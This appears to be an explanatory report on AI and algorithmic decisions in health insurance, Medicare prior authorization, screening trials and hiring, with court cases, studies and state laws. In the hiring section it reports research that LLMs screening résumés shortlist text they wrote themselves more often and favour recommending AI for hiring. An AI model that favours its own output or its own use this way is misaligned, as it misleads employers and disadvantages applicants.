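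A Senate investigation published in October 2024 found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled, from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. This doesn't establish that nH Predict caused the denials. The figures cover requests to begin care, while the lawsuit is mainly about decisions to end it. NaviHealth was also already using the tool in 2019.

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict denied anyone care. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but let the contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, and the remaining dispute is over whether it kept that promise. The plaintiffs argue that members overpaid because they did not get the human review.

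The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' judgement, how it evaluated and paid care coordinators, and what its internal AI Review Board did. The company doesn't have to disclose the tool's data or source code. The court left the question of whether the tool made coverage decisions for later.

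In May 2026, Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask the court to let them represent other members, and expected the case to be ready for trial around December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may be pushed back, because in September the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a new defence and asked both sides to propose changes to the timetable (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). The defence relies on a doctrine that generally stops people from suing over prices filed with a regulator. Humana, another large insurer that used the tool, faces a similar lawsuit, in which written arguments about a class action can continue until 22 December 2026 (*Scheduling Order*, 2025).

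Even a clear verdict might not show how many patients lost care they needed, because a doctor could have signed every denial, as the contract required, and still been wrong about many of them.

### Medicare's experiment in six states

Unlike private plans, traditional Medicare has seldom made doctors ask for approval in advance. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 15 treatments, including steroid injections for back pain, keyhole knee surgery and skin substitutes for wounds.

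Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, describes how it works:

1. The doctor uploads the reasons for a treatment to an online portal.
2. A technology company, a different one in each state, uses AI to assess the request.
3. If the AI's output is a denial, a clinician at the company has to review it.
4. The doctor should have an answer within 72 hours.

A doctor can instead treat the patient without asking, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

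CMS has a reasonable case for checking these treatments. It says they are often overused or have a history of fraud and waste, and it cites an estimate, covering far more than these 15 treatments, that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services of minimal benefit. CMS also reports that annual spending on skin substitutes alone rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, an increase that is hard to explain by patients' needs.

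Patients and doctors complain of delays and denials that nobody can explain. Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful back condition, told reporters Medicare had refused him a steroid injection three times. After the third refusal, he learned that AI was involved and was outraged that there was no person "at the other end". Under the pilot's rules, a clinician should have reviewed each refusal, but the public accounts don't show whether one did, or how carefully. The policy director of Washington's medical association said some patients had waited four weeks or longer. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports similar complaints, including from people who called the pilot "horrendous".

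These are individual accounts, and people whose requests went through smoothly have little reason to contact a journalist. The agency's own letters are stronger evidence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for records about the pilot and has published them in batches. The EFF interprets the first 1,000 or so pages as showing that the pilot has caused widespread delays and denials (Cohen, 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*). The second batch, released in October, includes letters CMS sent between January and March. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that CMS used them to challenge four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and suspicious patterns of denials.

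The letters show that CMS was watching the companies and that most of them had problems in the first three months. They don't show how many denials were wrong, or whether the AI or the clinicians were responsible. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that members of Congress were still asking CMS for more data in June.

The companies also have a financial reason to deny requests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that their pay depends on requests "that did not result in a paid claim". A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, but keeps it if the patient doesn't appeal. Suppose a company earns 10% of the price of each $1,000 treatment that Medicare doesn't pay for, and it wrongly denies 100 requests. If ten patients appeal and win, the company still earns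 $9,000 from the other 90 denials. A clinician who works for that company and sees only the requests its software has already rejected is poorly placed to check those decisions independently.

The payment rule also counts every unpaid request as a saving, whether the treatment would have been useless or would have let someone walk without pain. To distinguish the two, CMS would have to follow the patients who were refused treatment and compare their health with that of similar patients elsewhere.

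### Do doctors lose skills they stop using?

Requiring a clinician to review an output is also less useful if the clinician has become worse at the task. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, lists this loss of skill among its concerns about medical AI. It gives the example of a radiologist who gradually gets worse at reading scans without AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A large American study in 2014 linked each extra percentage point in this rate to a 3% lower risk of later bowel cancer.

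In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that began using such software in late 2021. Doctors there then examined some patients with AI and others without it. The researchers compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done in the three months after.

| | Examinations | Found an adenoma |
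|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive and less motivated when they work without it.

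This was an observational study, so something else could have changed at the same time. The computer scientist Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. The patients may also have differed. The bottom row of the table supports these doubts. In 21 randomised trials, software of this kind raised the average detection rate from about 36% to 44%, but the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had found without it a few months earlier. Unless their skills had declined so much that the software couldn't make up for it, some other change probably contributed.

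Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may have lost a habit instead, such as searching the whole screen when no box appears on it, and a habit might return quickly. The study didn't follow the doctors long enough to distinguish these possibilities. A better test would assign doctors at random to work with or without the software for a year and then have them all work without it.

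The study is still a good reason for hospitals to keep measuring how well doctors do without AI. If doctors' unaided performance really did fall, patients treated during a software outage would be worse off than if the hospital had never bought the software.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that AI can improve care comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this method or to one that used AI.

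In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists decided which women to call back for more tests.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
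| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women called back | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In a screening trial, radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers while doing 44% fewer readings, and they called back hardly any more healthy women. The main result, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening and before the next one is due. Some of these are cancers that the screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI was not more than 20% worse by this measure, and it did, but it didn't show that AI was better.

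Finding more cancers at screening isn't always good for patients. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and women who have them may have surgery they don't need. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the other cancers would have appeared later, the AI group should have fewer cancers at its next screening. If it doesn't, the software may be adding to overtreatment. The trial also hasn't shown whether AI prevents deaths, and it tested one product in one country with experienced radiologists.

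Even so, a hospital can learn much more from MASAI than from Epic's early figures. Interval cancers are usually found because a woman notices a lump or has other symptoms, regardless of the software's score, but the record of who had sepsis depended partly on doctors' suspicions, and WISeR counts unpaid claims. Because women were randomly assigned in MASAI, differences between the groups are also unlikely to explain the results, whereas nobody can say what would have happened to UnitedHealth's patients without nH Predict.

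The radiologists' role was clear as well. The software's score determined how many of them read a mammogram, but at least one read every image, and no score could dismiss a woman's case automatically. Clear roles aren't enough, since WISeR has them on paper too. In Sweden, though, nobody's pay depended on giving a particular answer, and researchers checked whether the arrangement worked.

Some radiologists in the trial may also have followed bad scores, as radiologists did in the earlier mammogram experiment. The trial measured the overall effect, so it doesn't rule out automation bias. For detection, at least, any harm from following bad scores was smaller than the benefit of finding cancers the radiologists would otherwise have missed.

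Loss of skill could complicate even this result. Both groups of women were screened at the same sites, so radiologists used to AI could also have been reading mammograms without it. If getting used to AI had made them less careful, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect happened in Poland, the standard method would have looked worse in the trial than it was before AI arrived. Comparing the standard group's detection rate with the same sites' rate before the trial would help check this, although the women and the equipment may also have changed.

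## What has gone wrong, and right, in hiring?

Unlike the Swedish researchers, who could count cancers, employers have no record of who is a good employee, so they have to train their models on proxies.

### What can a hiring model predict?

| Target | What it measures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the company hired before | Past managers' choices | Whether they chose well |
| Supervisors' ratings | A boss's opinion | Work the boss didn't see |
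| Length of stay | When someone left | Why they left, and how well they worked |
| Sales or calls handled | Output that is easy to count | Help given to colleagues, and luck |

Length of stay is a popular measure of a good hire because nobody can dispute the date someone left. But it rates a mediocre clerk who stays for lack of other offers above a talented one who leaves after six months for a better job. It can also favour people for reasons unrelated to the work. In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil describes how Xerox found that call centre workers with long commutes tended to quit sooner. The pattern was real, but Xerox had to decide whether using it was fair. Many of those workers lived in poorer neighbourhoods, so the company left commuting out of its model.

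The company has data on the last three targets only for people it hired, just as a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

Amazon's résumé-scoring software is the best-known failure. Jeffrey Dastin reported for Reuters in 2018 that a team there began building it in 2014. The team trained 500 models, each for a particular job and location, on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to programming skills, which nearly every applicant listed, and favoured verbs such as "executed" that were more common on men's résumés.

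Amazon made the models ignore the offending terms, but it couldn't be sure that other words wouldn't have the same effect. It disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the software recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but didn't rely on them alone. The case is good evidence that a model can learn bias from old résumés, but it doesn't show that anyone was denied a job because of the tool.

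### From 500 applications to one job

Suppose 500 people apply for a job and 50 of them would be excellent. Software ranks all 500, and the recruiter reads the top 25 résumés, interviews six people and hires one. The recruiter has the final say and may pass over the top-ranked applicant for the one ranked 19th. But the software has in effect rejected the other 475 people, including at least 25 of the excellent ones, without anyone reading their résumés.

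If 15 of the 25 people on the shortlist are excellent, the recruiter will think highly of the software, because 25 résumés picked at random would have included only two or three excellent people. The other 35 excellent applicants are among the 475 the software rejected. The recruiter can't override those mistakes without seeing them. The company needed only one person, so the recruiter has little reason to look for the mistakes, which harm almost no one but the applicants.

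Shortlisting only a few applicants also magnifies small biases. Suppose men and women apply in equal numbers and are equally able, and their scores follow the same bell curve, except that a quirk of the model lowers every woman's score by a fifth of a standard deviation.

| Share of applicants who go forward | Men | Women | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 54% | 46% | 0.85 |
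| Top 5% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 0.66 |

The bias in the scores is the same in both rows. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so the same model could look acceptable at one employer and discriminatory at another that interviews fewer people.

Employers rank applicants because they get so many. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that more than 356 million applications went through one supplier's recruiting software, Workday's, in 2024 and led to about 27 million job offers. At five minutes each, reading the applications would have taken about 30 million hours.

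### Do recruiters correct a biased shortlist?

Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested how AI recommendations affect people's choice of job candidates in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people recruited online to choose three of five candidates to interview for each of several jobs. Two candidates were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with equally good résumés, and the fifth was unqualified. Names and details such as membership of an Asian student union indicated race. Participants chose first without AI and then with recommendations that the researchers had made neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

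Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose each group equally often. With biased recommendations, they chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time, whichever group it was. Some followed biased recommendations that they considered poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job.

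Few of these choices were over-reliance as defined so far, because the four qualified candidates were equally good and a participant might sensibly let the software choose among them. The discrimination is visible only across many choices, so a manager who checks one shortlist at a time has nothing to correct. Professional recruiters might behave differently, particularly if they knew the job well enough to see differences between the candidates.

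Real LLMs can have biases of this kind. *BiasLab* (2026) summarises earlier work by Wilson and Caliskan, who found that models screening résumés favoured names associated with white people in 85% of cases, and never favoured Black men's names over white men's.

LLMs may also rate their own writing more highly. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang, 2025) simulated hiring for 24 occupations and found that candidates whose résumé was written by the same LLM that screened it were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. An employer who checked only for bias by race or sex would miss this. The advantage also has nothing to do with the job, except perhaps where the job involves using an LLM. Simple changes that made it harder for the models to recognise their own text cut the bias by more than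 half. *BiasLab* found that the LLMs it tested uniformly favoured using AI in hiring, so an employer shouldn't rely on one for advice about whether to buy such a system.

### Less effort with a better tool

Better software can make the people who use it less careful. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés, with AI recommendations of varying quality. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024) explains that the recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability. The data came from an international test of adult skills, so there was a correct answer for every applicant, which is rare in hiring research.

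Recruiters with a better AI were less accurate than those with a worse one. According to Big Think, they spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and didn't improve with practice, while recruiters with the worse AI got better at working with it. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the worse AI is right about 75 of 100 applicants, and a careful recruiter corrects 15 of its 25 mistakes without adding any. Together they get 90 right. If the better AI is right about 85 and the recruiter accepts all its judgments, they get 85 right. But if the careful recruiter had corrected only eight of the worse AI's mistakes, they would have got 83 right, two fewer than with the better AI. So Dell'Acqua's result isn't a general reason to buy worse software. An employer should test the recruiter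 and the software together, because the software's accuracy alone doesn't predict how well they will do.

It would also help to know how accurate the software is without a recruiter. A recruiter who accepts every recommendation adds cost but no accuracy, and the employer could either give that person a reason to pay attention or stop describing the process as human review.

### Managers who overrode the test

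But paying attention doesn't always help. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that hired for low-skilled service jobs with high turnover. The companies introduced an online test that rated applicants green (most promising), yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they liked.

Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it. Hoffman and colleagues then counted how often each manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Managers who made more of these exceptions got workers who left sooner. If those managers had been using something valuable that the test missed, such as how an applicant came across in an interview, their workers should have stayed at least as long as other managers' workers.

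A manager might make many exceptions because the branch is an unpleasant place to work and good applicants turn it down. Hoffman and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing hires within the same branch, and by looking at green applicants whom managers had passed over and hired later. Those workers stayed longer than the yellow ones hired ahead of them. This is fairly strong evidence that overrides made things worse on average, although some managers may have overridden the test well.

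Managers may also have cared about something other than how long a hire stayed, such as how fast they worked. For the jobs where the companies recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that exceptions led to higher productivity. Neither length of stay nor output per hour measures kindness to customers, which could also have been a manager's reason for choosing an applicant rated yellow.

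### Interviews with a machine

The economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel tested a different use of AI in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). They worked with a recruitment company that was filling customer service jobs in the Philippines, and randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters decided whom to hire based on the interview and a standard test.

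The AI's interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days, although recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI, and those with lower test scores were more likely to pick it. Transcripts showed that the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to the decision.

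The AI collected evidence but made no recommendation, so recruiters had to decide for themselves, with no answer to anchor on. It also gave them more information about each applicant, whereas a ranking limits how many applicants they see.

The figures for starting work and staying need to be read together. Since both rose by nearly the same amount, the share of new workers who lasted a month barely changed:

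1.17 / 1.18 ≈ 0.99

So the AI interviews produced more hires, who stayed about as long as other hires. That is valuable to a company struggling to fill jobs. But a month is a short time, and the study doesn't show whether those workers were good at the job a year later. Results from entry-level customer service also may not apply to hiring a surgeon or a head teacher.

None of these studies tracked how rejected applicants did elsewhere. An employer can learn something about such applicants by interviewing people its model is unsure about. Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman tried this in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), using past applications for professional jobs at a large American company. Their algorithm gave extra credit to applicants with unusual backgrounds, because interviewing them would provide more new information. It selected a more diverse group than the company's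 recruiters did, and the people it selected were more likely to get an offer. A standard algorithm trained only to predict success also improved the chance of an offer, but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. "Success" still meant that the company wanted to hire the person, so the algorithm could have repeated the interviewers' mistakes.

### Mobley v. Workday

Rejected applicants rarely learn whether software ranked them, so they have seldom sued. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and that all of them rejected him, sometimes within hours. A quick rejection suggests that no person read the application, but it doesn't show that AI was responsible, because a simple rule, such as rejecting anyone without a required licence, would be just as fast.

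The case against Workday rests on disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate. In May 2025 she let people over 40 join a collective age-discrimination claim. In June 2026 she ruled that California's discrimination law could cover Workday's screening for jobs in other states, because the company allegedly acted from its California headquarters (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software picks up proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment history.

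In September the plaintiffs asked to represent whole classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the group claiming age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. A hearing on both requests is scheduled for 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

Workday's main argument is that it "made none of the decisions". Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its other arguments. Of the three disputed features, one compares a résumé with a job advertisement, one measures how well an application matches the job, and one finds past applicants for recruiters. Each employer chooses whether to switch them on and how to set them up. Workday says there is no evidence that the tools scored most of the 15,000. It adds that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection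 or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because with about 13 applications for every offer, most people will report rejection or silence wherever they apply. To find out whether the features disadvantage older people, someone would have to compare how often older and younger applicants succeed with the features on and with them off. Workday says that the data handed over in the case contain no ages and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation. If so, the court may not be able to use those records to answer the question it has to decide, even though there are millions of them.

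The case also depends on the doctrine of disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using the doctrine to enforce civil rights law. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still rely on it. Workday has argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, and HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view.

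### The case against Eightfold

Another lawsuit does not require proving discrimination. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and another applicant sued Eightfold AI, whose software predicts how well applicants fit a job. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), they allege that the software labels people as a "team player" or an "introvert" before any person reads their application. Bloomberg Government reports that they also allege the company scraped data on more than a billion workers.

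The plaintiffs say these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that also covers background checks for jobs. If so, applicants have the right to be notified and to dispute mistakes, whether or not the score is biased. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) thinks the argument is stronger the more a tool infers someone's qualities rather than organising facts, such as dates of employment.

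In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and that the software analyses information applicants provide (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). The outcome may depend largely on where the data came from. An employer that ranks the résumés it receives is doing what employers have always done, but a supplier that adds information from elsewhere looks more like a credit bureau. In October, Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) still described the question as undecided.

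If the plaintiffs won, applicants could correct a false job title, but this would help them less when an accurate title led to a bad inference.

### What employers now have to do

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires employers to get an independent bias audit every year before using certain automated hiring tools, publish the results, and give candidates ten business days' notice. The audit compares selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity, much like the ratio in the table above. It doesn't cover age or disability, set a pass mark, or test whether the scores predict good work.

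The law applies only if a tool substantially helps or replaces human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found 18 published audits. Some of the others may not have used a covered tool, but outsiders can't tell which. Mills reports that the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, partly because complaints had gone to the wrong place. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

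California has no equivalent audit. Rules from its Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, confirm that discrimination law covers automated hiring tools and require employers to keep related records for four years. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have regulated AI in hiring, promotion and dismissal, partly because, according to HR Dive, he thought its notice requirements would cover "even the most innocuous tools". On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower bill. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and if they rely mainly on one, a person must corroborate the decision. The law takes effect in July 2027 and doesn't cover hiring, so it will give job applicants less protection from automated decisions than employees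 facing dismissal.

Colorado goes furthest in protecting applicants. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed on 14 May 2026, replaces a broader 2024 law that never took effect. Employers' duties begin on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay them. The law applies when an algorithm's output is more than a trivial factor in a hiring decision and affects the result, including by ranking people, so an employer can't avoid the law by having a recruiter choose from the algorithm's shortlist.

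Employers must tell applicants that they use such a system. If it influences a rejection, they must explain its role in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can then correct false personal data, but not a prediction or score, and can ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must be someone who has the authority to change the decision, looks at the underlying evidence, and "does not default to the system output". Few laws describe automation bias so directly, though an employer would find it hard to prove that a reviewer hadn't defaulted to the output. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem first.

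Employers have to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". In the invented example, nobody read the résumés of 475 applicants. If all of them asked for a review and each review took 20 minutes, a recruiter would need about 158 hours, or four working weeks, for a single job.

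## When is it right to follow the algorithm?

Having a person review a decision often doesn't improve it. The hiring managers who most often overrode a test got workers who left sooner, and researchers have been finding similar results since the 1920s. Laws that give people a right to human review, such as Colorado's, are based on the idea that it improves decisions.

### Experts against formulas

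In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. An expert using the clinical method thinks the facts over and reaches a judgement. The statistical method combines the facts with a formula or table, so anyone who applies it correctly gets the same answer.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the first such comparison to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as his age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists, making their own predictions, were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left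 many cases undecided.

A 1943 study compared college counsellors' predictions of students' grades with those of a formula that used only an aptitude score and high school grades. The counsellors had both, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less well.

By Grove and Meehl's count, the formula did at least as well as the experts in all of the roughly 20 comparisons Meehl found. A later analysis covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly better in 64, the experts were clearly better in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A clear difference was roughly 60% correct against 50%. Grove, Zald and colleagues put the formulas' average advantage at about 10% in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. The experts had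 more information than the formula in most of the studies, and their training and experience made little difference.

One likely reason is that people are better at collecting facts than at combining them. An expert may give a prisoner's age a lot of weight one day and little the next, while a formula always gives it the same weight. But Burgess's method still depended on expert opinion about which facts were favourable. The studies are evidence for using a formula to combine the facts, but they don't show that we can choose those facts without a theory.

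The comparisons also scored experts and formulas against the same recorded outcome. If that outcome is a poor proxy, as the cost of care was for patients' needs, a formula can score higher just by predicting the proxy more accurately. An expert who was trying to judge need would score lower but might still choose the right patients.

### Why people both avoid and prefer algorithms

If formulas do so well, people who ignore them are making a serious mistake. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. One task was to predict how well business school applicants would do. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less likely to choose it than participants who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat the person. Dietvorst and colleagues called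 this algorithm aversion.

Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, which they named algorithm appreciation. Their participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answers. They shifted their answers further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people.

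Both findings can be true because the participants made different comparisons. Most of Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and they were usually choosing between its advice and advice from strangers. The preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own estimate, and experienced forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did. Someone can reasonably prefer an algorithm to a stranger, prefer their own judgement to both, and lose faith in the algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

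Knowing whether people prefer algorithmic or human advice isn't enough to judge whether they rely on algorithms the right amount. Suppose people would do best to move their own estimates 80% of the way towards an algorithm's. Someone who moves 40% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate, but only 30% towards a human adviser's, prefers the algorithm and still relies on it too little.

### The Danish urine test experiment

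Measuring this kind of under-reliance requires knowing how much a piece of evidence should change someone's estimate. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, designed an experiment in which this could be calculated, with 372 Danish primary care physicians. Each read six invented cases of a suspected urinary tract infection, estimated the chance of infection, saw a test result and estimated again. Some physicians saw results from a dipstick, a familiar strip that changes colour in urine, and the others saw results from a hypothetical AI tool that used the dipstick result and the patient's medical history.

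Huang and colleagues told both groups that their test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. A positive result is therefore twice as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one (0.80 / 0.40), and a negative result is a third as likely (0.20 / 0.60). If the chance of infection was 50% beforehand, the odds of 1 to 1 become

- 2 to 1 after a positive result, or 67%
- 1 to 3 after a negative result, or 25%

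These figures are the same for both tests, but the physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points for the dipstick and 10.9 for the AI, which is 41% less. About a third of the physicians who saw the AI's results barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those who saw the dipstick's. The physicians who barely responded to the AI often said they distrusted it or couldn't see how it worked. Their clinics were no different from those of the physicians who used it on several measures of prescribing and quality of care.

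Some caution about the AI would make sense in a real clinic, because physicians have years of experience with dipsticks and a supplier's accuracy figures may not hold up, as Michigan's doctors found with the first Epic sepsis model. But general caution doesn't fully explain how the physicians responded. Those who did use the AI responded to its positive results as strongly as others did to a positive dipstick, and underweighted only its negative results, which should have moved them more. Medical training teaches that a negative dipstick of this kind is good for ruling infection out, and the physicians apparently didn't apply the same reasoning to an unfamiliar tool with the same numbers. As a result, those who had meant to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

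The same physicians also gave some evidence too much weight. In three further cases, they saw both the AI result and the dipstick result. Huang and colleagues told half of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, and repeated this beside every case. Those physicians should have moved their estimates about 7 points less than the others, but they moved them by almost the same amount.

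Suppose again that the chance of infection is 50% and the AI's result is positive, which raises it to 67%. If the AI has made full use of the dipstick, a positive dipstick adds nothing. A physician who treats it as new evidence, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 50%, multiplies the odds by another 1.4:

2 × 1.4 = 2.8, and 2.8 / 3.8 ≈ 74%

In comparable cases, physicians prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often when they saw a redundant positive dipstick beside the AI's positive result.

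The patients were invented, so nobody can say which prescriptions were mistakes, and the physicians had no chance to learn from using the tool. But they were practising doctors, whereas 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. Experience with a tool may reduce the distrust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists reading scans for blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, and the share later fell. Some of those rejections were probably right, so the fall alone doesn't prove that the radiologists got better at using the AI.

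### When a person makes the AI worse

People who discount good advice can do worse than the adviser. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

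Combining people with AI beat either alone where the people were more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was more accurate. One set of experiments shows this pattern well because the AI's accuracy was the same in each task, at 73%.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

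Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. With hotel reviews, people were only slightly better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

The experiments may understate how well people can work with AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues found that only ten of the 74 underlying studies had any conditions in which participants learned the correct answers (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, 2026). Human–AI combinations tended to do better with that feedback, especially if the AI also explained its output. But no study compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

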